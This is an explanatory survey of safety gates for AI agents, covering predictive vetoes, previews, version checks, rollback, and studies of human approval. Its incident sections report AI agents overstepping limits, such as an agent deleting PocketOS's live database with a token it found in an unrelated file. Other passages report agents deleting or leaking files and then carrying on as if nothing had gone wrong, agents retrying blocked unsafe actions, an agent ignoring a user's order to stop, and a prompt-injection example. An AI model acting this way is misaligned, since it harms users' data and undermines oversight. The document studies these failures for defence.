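| Normal prediction | Unchanged | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | Unchanged | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | From the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With an irrelevant explanation, the agent was at least as safe as with the real one. The prediction could still have been useful, because the four corruptions of the explanation left the risk verdict intact. The gate could still block actions judged dangerous, although the agent didn't learn why. Being blocked may have been enough to make the agent try something else or give up. The real explanation seems to have mainly helped Qwen find another way to finish the task.

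The explanation mattered more for Gemini, whose safety and completion scores both fell when it was missing, damaged or irrelevant. GLM behaved more like Qwen, becoming safer but completing less.

Only the reversed prediction changed the verdict, and it gave the best safety score in the table. The gate now refused actions that the world model predicted would be safe. Most actions are harmless, so the agent could do very little and had few chances to break rules. Under the same conditions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

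These tests don't show whether the verdicts themselves are useful or whether any interruption would have a similar effect. A better test would compare the veto's refusals with the same number made at random. If random refusals made the agent just as safe, the benefit would come from the interruptions, and a much simpler check could provide them.

### When the feedback is right

Feedback from the sandbox should be more reliable than a prediction. Replacing the normal prediction with sandbox feedback raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, so unreliable predictions seem to have been a large part of Gemini's problem. But the sandbox slightly lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

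None of the three agents became completely safe, partly because the sandbox tests only the proposed action. It can show that moving a file to a workspace folder breaks no rule, but not that the agent will later make the folder public.

A correct refusal can also fail to prevent harm if the agent tries again. In one household chore, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output included advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried to do so, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but this time the world model gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour and the safety check failed.

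### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues agree more about safety than about completed tasks. Both found that a veto based on predictions made every agent they tested safer in digital tasks. The gains look larger in Chen and colleagues' results, but the two teams measured safety differently, so the sizes aren't comparable.

SafePred also raised its agent's completion rate on OS-Harm from 22% to 35%, whereas the constraint in HarnessAudit left completion unchanged or lowered it. The agents' abilities probably explain much of this difference. SafePred's agent, GPT-4o, is an older model that completed few OS-Harm tasks alone, and a different model reviewed each of its steps and suggested alternatives. SafePred's policy against actions that don't serve the task also made it partly a planning aid. Zhao and colleagues' agents already scored between 84 and 90 for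 completion, and in the main tests their advice came from a copy of the same model, so they had less to gain.

It is harder to explain why there was no consistent benefit in the household chores. Digital tasks often have written rules about access, which a language model can compare with a proposed action. Physical hazards may depend more on details that the model gets wrong, such as whether a power strip has a switch.

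Madapathi tested more directly whether better predictions make a better veto, using artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables with known equations. A planner predicted the next three steps after each of six candidate actions. It discarded any action predicted to push a safety variable past its limit, then chose the best of the rest, or declined to act if none remained. Declining was correct in a quarter of the cases.

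Madapathi scored violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that has the true equations and 1 matches a planner that assumes nothing will change. A model that learned which variables affect which scored 0.25 on the smaller systems and 0.41 on the larger ones, while the best ordinary models scored 0.31 and 0.53. The gap on the smaller systems was small enough to be noise, but it widened when an action changed two variables at once, which none of the models had seen in training. The model with the most accurate predictions also had the fewest violations, so accuracy seems to matter when the veto uses the predictions directly.

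Madapathi has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, of a 36-fold reduction in violations. The model in that version had learned no links between the variables, and the test mostly measured whether a model predicted that a variable set to a value would have that value. In the new tests, even the planner with the true equations had violations in 3.7% to 16% of cases, depending on the system, because of random noise in the system and in the planner's observations.

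## When is a dry run safe, and when does it touch the real world?

A gate can work without a model's prediction. Many tools can list the changes a command would make, and an agent can often run the command on a copy, or keep the result in a holding area until someone accepts it. If none of these is possible, the agent can take a backup and make the real change. The table compares these options for the customer migration.

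| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's prediction | Likely effects, including some in other programs | Anything the model doesn't contain | Nothing, unless the model first queries the live system |
| Tool's own preview | The planned changes, such as two columns added and one removed | Faults that depend on the data, and values that don't exist yet | Usually nothing, but some previews need scratch space and erase it |
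| Run on a sandbox copy | The true result for every row in the copy | Programs outside the copy, and anything that changed since someone made it | Any real system that the sandbox can still reach |
| Staged change awaiting commit | The exact result, ready for review | Effects that start only after commit | Other users, if staging locks the data |
| Real change with a backup | The true result, including a broken billing program | Slow damage that appears after the backup has expired | Everyone who uses the system, until someone restores the backup |

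Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other cloud services from a written description, has a widely used preview command, "plan", which lists what Terraform would create, change and destroy. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, publishes a sample plan for creating four items. It marks one item's ID as "known after apply" because the ID won't exist until Terraform creates the item, so no preview can fully show a later step that depends on that ID.

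Prisma's offline preview misses a different kind of problem. As Madden explains, it only compares two descriptions of the database's structure. It would flag deleting the old name column as destructive, but it couldn't show that "van Dyke" will lose its "van", because it never reads the names.

A backup only helps after something has gone wrong, so it has to be recent and quick to restore. If a migration breaks a company's website at noon and the company restores that morning's backup, it loses every order customers placed in between.

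### When something changes after the check

A preview describes the system at one moment, and another user may change the system before the agent acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, calls this the gap between the time of check and the time of use, and builds a set of tests around it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a live web page can change while the language model is still choosing what to do.

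One remedy is a version check. The database gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. If the agent planned its write when the record was at version 17, the database carries it out only if the record is still at that version. The check and the write have to be a single operation, or the record could change between them.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several such checks on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, including deleting a stored file and granting someone access. In most trials, a second program made a change just before the agent's write. Half of these changes made the write unsafe and half were harmless. For example, an agent might be about to publish a dataset that has passed validation. If the data then fails validation, publishing is unsafe. If someone only adds an audit note, publishing is still safe, even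 though both changes raise the version number.

| Check | Harmful changes followed by an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 100% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The separate check didn't help here because the second program always made its change between the check and the write. In the paper, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of all trials, which was every trial with a harmful change. When changes arrived at random times, the same check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between check and write lasted only a fraction of a millisecond. Agents that acted on data they had read 0.3 seconds earlier, without checking again, made unsafe writes in 66% of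 attempts in one of the busiest tests. A check just before the write therefore removes most of the ordinary risk, but approving a preview ten minutes beforehand doesn't.

Checking the conditions gave the best results, but somebody has to list the right ones. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their list didn't cover, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three but missed the other two, because those changes happened in other tables and left the record itself untouched. In one, an agent deleted a stored file just after another job had started to depend on it. A migration could also pass every listed condition and still break the billing program if none of the conditions covered that program.

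With the missing condition added, the check detected jobs that already depended on the file. But if a job was registering its dependence at that moment, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials. The error disappeared only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

The software around the model should also keep the version number, because a model can copy it wrongly. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. When the check relied on the model's number, 14.7% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the wrong number sometimes matched the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the check used the number the software had recorded.

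A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a record's version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of it. The models retried the unsafe action 48% of the time. When the researchers instead told them which condition had failed and gave them the record's current value, the models retried less than 2% of the time.

Some tools already have version checks. In HashiCorp's version of Terraform for teams, a saved plan takes effect only after someone confirms it, and the software automatically discards stale plans. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that identifies its current structure, and a migration won't start unless the marker matches the structure it was written for. That would stop an agent from running the customer migration on the wrong database, or on one where an earlier migration had stopped halfway. But the marker covers only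 structure, so it would still match if a customer named "van Dyke" signed up after the test on the copy.

### What an agent can run early

In speculative execution, an agent guesses the result of one step so that it can start a later step before the first has finished. If the guess is right, the agent saves time; if not, it discards the work and redoes the later step. Like an imagined step, a discarded attempt should leave the real world unchanged.

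Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, decides whether a guess is worthwhile from its expected value:

EV = P × L − (1 − P) × C

P is the chance that the guess is useful, L is the value of the time saved, and C is the price of the computing. If a guess has an 80% chance of saving time worth 10 cents and the computing costs 5 cents, the expected value is 7 cents. The formula has no term for the harm from an email sent to the wrong person, so Fareed applies it only to actions that have already passed a separate test. Together with an addition by Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, the test lets an action run early if at least one of these is true:

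- It only reads.
- Repeating it adds no further effect, so a corrected attempt replaces the mistaken one.
- Software holds back its effect until commit.
- A later action can compensate for it, as a cancellation does for a booking.

Fareed lists the first three, and Song and colleagues add compensation but reject the second condition. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file even once is a loss. Fareed's version requires the mistaken and corrected attempts to end in the same state. That works if the agent guessed a record's contents wrongly, because the second write replaces the first, but not if it wrote to the wrong record.

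| Action | Can it run early? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Usually | Read it again before commit if it might have changed, and ask first if it contains secrets |
| Editing a file | Yes, in a staged copy | Leave the original alone until someone accepts the edit |
| Sending an email | No, but the agent can write it | Hold the message in a queue until commit |
| Charging a card | No, but the agent can prepare the charge | Hold the request until commit, and give it a unique key so that a retry doesn't charge twice |

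An idempotency key prevents a retried request from charging a customer twice, but it doesn't help if the first charge was for the wrong amount or went to the wrong customer. A refund can return the money, but the customer may already have seen the charge or run short of funds.

Confidence in the guess is a poor substitute for these conditions. Song and colleagues simulated streams of 400 tool calls in which the software guessed each call from the user's previous ones. With no gate, an average of 124 wrong and irreversible actions ran early. Requiring a close match between the new request and an old one reduced this to 40. A gate that delayed every tool labelled as unsafe reduced it to zero, though it also delayed about 41 correct actions. That gate reaches zero by design, but only if the labels are correct. Requests that need different actions can look almost identical, such as yesterday's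 request to pay one supplier and today's request to pay another. In a test on recorded requests, some wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995 out of 1.

### Rolling back and compensating

An agent's local changes and its effects on other people need different treatment. *Cordon* (2026) restores local data to its earlier state if a task fails, but delays, audits or compensates for a message or a request to an outside service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

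*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The paper's software makes the reservations immediately, because the agent needs real answers from the providers and can cancel later. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, the software discards the email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order.

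Mohammadi and colleagues tested their software with 500 emails that should have gone out and 500 that shouldn't. It sent all of the first group and none of the second. They also made 30% of an agent's calls fail during shopping tasks. With their software, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving behind duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring saved checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, but that method can't take back an email. Six other methods, including one that relied on compensation alone, each finished no more than 7% of the tasks cleanly.

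Compensation is weaker than rollback because the action really happened. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, another traveller may have missed out on the room in the meantime, and the cancellation itself may fail. Holding actions back also has a limit, because if the agent commits two emails and the second fails, the software can't recall the first.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

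Coding agents often work directly on a person's files, where most commands take effect immediately. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026 in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) The reports include 205 issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Agents had done confirmed harm in 158 cases, another 49 reports demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

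The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

In the 207 cases of harm or attack, the agent most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%). The other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. About 42% of the cases affected something outside the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

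Most reports had more than one cause, so the counts below overlap.

| Where the failure occurred | Reports | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | It took a wrong action, such as deleting files it should have archived (130) |
| The software around the model | 218 | A safeguard failed (147) |
| The user's review | 105 | The user had turned on automatic approval (80) |

Many safeguards failed because they checked a command's wording instead of its effect. A filter that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Sandboxes often blocked legitimate work while leaving the files inside them unprotected.

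These figures are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often agents damage files. We can't calculate that rate from them because nobody knows how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to write about a disaster than a near miss.

The proposed remedy is a file system called YoloFS. It stages every change until the user commits it, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can see what changed and undo it. Staging can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS also lets the user set permissions for each file or folder. These apply whichever command the agent uses.

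The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects where a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten projects and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, no damage reached the original files. The agent noticed and reversed the problem in eight projects but accepted the result in three. In one of those three, it saw that a script had deleted the source code and treated this as a normal part of deployment.

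In those three cases, the user still had to notice the damage before committing. That was fairly easy in projects of 10 to 41 lines, but it could be much harder in a long list of changes, especially for a user worn down by approval requests. YoloFS reduced those requests to an average of 0.4 per task on 112 routine tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with almost the same success rate.

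### The PocketOS deletion

YoloFS stages only files, so it wouldn't have held back the deletion of a remote database. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted one belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credentials problem while working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It sent the delete request to Railway, which hosted the database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. Asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the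 deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own mistake may not be accurate, but this agent, like the July one, confused a live system with a disposable one.

Crane initially believed the newest usable backup was three months old, because Railway kept each volume's backups inside that volume. Car rental companies had customers arriving that Saturday and no record of their bookings. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the data, which both companies confirmed. Abdelwahab adds in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

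The two accounts disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that they couldn't limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab writes that they could limit it to a single project and environment, but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear, and this token had access to the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the live website's domains might still have allowed it, because none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes is limited to a particular operation.

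Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. The delay is an example of a staged change, and had it been in place, the deletion would have caused a brief interruption at worst.

### The planning command in July

The July incident shows how a preview can itself cause damage. In a post excerpted by the AI Incident Database, the developer wrote that it happened within ten minutes of trying Claude Code. According to Antipov's retelling, which is the fullest account, the agent ran a Prisma command called "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command used the live database as its scratch space, so it emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an old set of migration files. Two tables disappeared entirely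 because they were newer than those files. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and reported it.

A filter that looks for dangerous words could easily allow a command called "diff". The table shows what other safeguards would have done in each case.

| Safeguard | PocketOS, April | Personal project, July |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Only if it had identified the volume as live and someone had acted on that | The preview caused the loss, but one that works offline, like Prisma 8's, would have avoided it |
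| Sandbox | Not the staging environment, because the agent could use a token that reached live systems | Yes, with a disposable database and no access to the live one |
| Narrower credential | Yes, if it couldn't delete live volumes | Yes, if it couldn't delete live tables |
| Separate backup | No, but a recent one would have made recovery much faster | No, though backups helped restore most of the data |

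Of the safeguards in the table, only a narrower credential would have worked in both cases without relying on the agent to recognize which system was live. A sandbox needs the same restriction, because working on a copy offers little protection if the agent also has credentials for the original. Agents have reached real systems from test environments in other cases too.

Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. That might have worked at PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion. In July, it could have worked only if the person had noticed that the address in a routine planning command belonged to the live database.

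## How well do people judge actions they are asked to approve?

Asking for confirmation protects a live database only if the person asked notices the danger. Researchers have recently measured how often people notice it and have tried several ways to help them.

### What agents ask people to approve

Coding agents mostly request approval for commands and file edits. Personal agents, which use someone's email, files and shopping accounts, request approval for actions whose consequences are more familiar. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may need further review before it sends a message, deletes a record, changes who has access to something, makes a purchase or shares sensitive information. A card describes the app and the proposed action, which the user can refuse or approve once. For some actions, the user can also approve similar ones in future.

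Users can also choose in advance how often ChatGPT asks:

- "Always ask" covers reading information as well as changing it.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but not make changes without asking.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves those automatically. ChatGPT may ask about riskier actions or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. OpenAI warns that this carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide settings.

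Purchases have stricter rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how its personal agents, called dots, can pay without seeing the user's card details. Every purchase requires a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a fingerprint or face scan. A fingerprint shows who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the list. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time.

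For other actions, dots follow built-in rules and any Custom Rules the user adds, and a separate check runs before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent that operates a web browser, explains that the agent pauses at logins so the user can take over. It also advises against requests like "Check my email and handle everything." A request that broad makes it hard to tell when the agent has gone too far.

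Software also has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked people to approve most edits and commands by default. Anthropic then began switching the default to a classifier that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human approval.

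A research company hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automated check judged the same commands.

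The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
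| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. These commands were apparently harder for people too, so a person is a weaker backup than one would expect from the 13.6%. If a tester had reviewed everything that the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

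People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different testers, not the same people at different times. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Still, the drop is large and consistent with fatigue.

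The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to recognize the address in it. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the check the default. The published figures cover only dangerous commands, so they compare miss rates but not how often the testers and the check would have stopped harmless work.

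Evidence from real use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had their own work at stake, but they chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

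### Why people reject more plans than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may examine plans more closely, as Anthropic infers, but the rejection rates alone don't establish this.

Two reviewers can both reject 3% of an agent's requests and still differ widely in how many dangerous actions they stop. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random stops, on average, less than one of the dangerous ones.

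A plan also gives people more to object to. If each step had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, people would reject 39% of 16-step plans, even if they paid no more attention to each step than they do to a single command. Many of those objections would have nothing to do with danger. A developer might reject a plan because it would take too long or because they prefer another design.

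A fairer comparison would put the same dangers in plans and in single prompts, then count how many people noticed them. Plans come before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and there are fewer of them to read than single prompts. But they can leave out the dangerous detail. A plan for the July repair might have mentioned comparing two database structures without giving the address that caused the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

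### How approval changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Manual approval was the default, so some of the increase probably came from users who had always wanted fewer approval requests and learned how to turn them off.

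Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work when a long task drifts off course, but it would have helped little at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

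Other users write rules that remove most of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage and leaks described earlier.

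Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. Users have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while trying to finish a task, and after many routine approvals they stop paying close attention. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Over time, they may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. Bainbridge, writing in 1983, called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important moments and rotating reviewers. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies.

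Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect among people who review code written by AI agents. Habituation means responding less to something after meeting it many times. They followed 400 reviewers on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The difference is larger between the first and last tenth:

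| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

These approval rates are far below the 97% for Claude Code's prompts, partly because a reviewer can comment on a change without approving or rejecting it.

The rival explanation is that the agents' code got better, so reviewers were right to approve more of it. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, but Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that better code explains the whole increase. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, and the code changes didn't get smaller. Reviewers also became less likely to approve code written by people in the same projects, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient.

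The comparison with human code doesn't establish habituation, because better agents would produce the same pattern. Comments could have dropped because reviewers stopped reading or because they found fewer faults. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a change spent waiting in a queue, so it is a poor measure of reading time. The pattern by experience is the best evidence for habituation, but without a measure of the code's quality, Yu and colleagues can't rule out justified trust. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because every planted command was dangerous.

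### Choosing when to interrupt

If people's attention runs out, asking them less often and at better moments might help. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error and explained how to fix it. The agent then redid everything from that point.

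Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for choosing when the agent should stop for a check. Suppose the person has confirmed every step up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes the same time to inspect or redo, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × R(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + R(m − 1)]

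Here c is the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction, and r the time to redo one step. R(x) is the shortest expected time remaining once the person knows that every step up to x is right. The sum covers each step m where the first error might be. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the total.

For example, suppose a task has 16 steps that take ten seconds each to redo, and the agent makes a mistake at step 3. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 14 steps, which takes 140 seconds. If they check after step 4, it has to redo only two steps, which takes 20 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 15, the check after step 4 saves no time.

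In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with a check only at the end and once with checkpoints chosen by the formula. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

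This experiment measured time, not how many dangers people caught. The formula assumes that people who check a wrong result always notice the error, but in the earlier study they failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step, but checking an irreversible action afterwards is too late, however much time it saves on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check for high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent seems.

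### Showing what an action would complete

Even a well-timed prompt can leave out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the person knows where the file's contents came from.

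They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
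| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last screen would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the action would send it to the auditor. It would highlight the earlier steps that support this, but the person would decide whether sending the attachment breaks the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens each resulted in 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. People using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

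Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. Even with the short description, they stopped 45% of the unsafe ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, though the tasks were very different. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a person who spent 33 seconds on each would read for about nine hours per dangerous request, and few people would keep that up.

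A detailed screen is more practical if people see it for only a small share of actions. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. If people reviewed only those, they would read about eight requests per 1,000 actions, which would take less than five minutes. However, some other process would first have to identify which actions were irreversible.

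The last screen also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software failed to identify 13 of 120 violations, marking six as unknown and missing the other seven. An incomplete summary could falsely reassure a person who trusts it. Hossain and colleagues propose testing whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

### Letting people write the rules in advance

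People might make better decisions before the work starts, when they aren't in a hurry to finish it. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The extra actions included buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

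One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and left the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that ran | Average time spent |
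|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 142 s |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60% | 129 s |

The group that wrote rules let the most unrequested actions through. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained statistically significant, but the difference from the second did not. Yan assigned some later participants directly to the rules group instead of at random, but the pattern was similar without them.

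The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the "ask" rules sent back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, and the participants' "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. A "never" rule for private data would have done no harm, because both actions in that category went beyond the request. But participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could offer to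 allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

Some unrequested actions are reasonable to approve. In the group that decided every time, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. A better sign of poor judgement is that people contradicted themselves. Under "ask" rules, participants were asked about 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. No money or real data was at stake, so people might be stricter with their own accounts. But they might not realize that they need to be, because participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

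The study can't show why people who wrote rules approved more than the others, because they saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back, and so their prompts weren't directly comparable. But the group with the model saw all seven unrequested actions, because the model sent every one of them to the person. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words that the other groups saw. People still approved 46% of these actions, which then ran.

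## Who or what should hold the gate?

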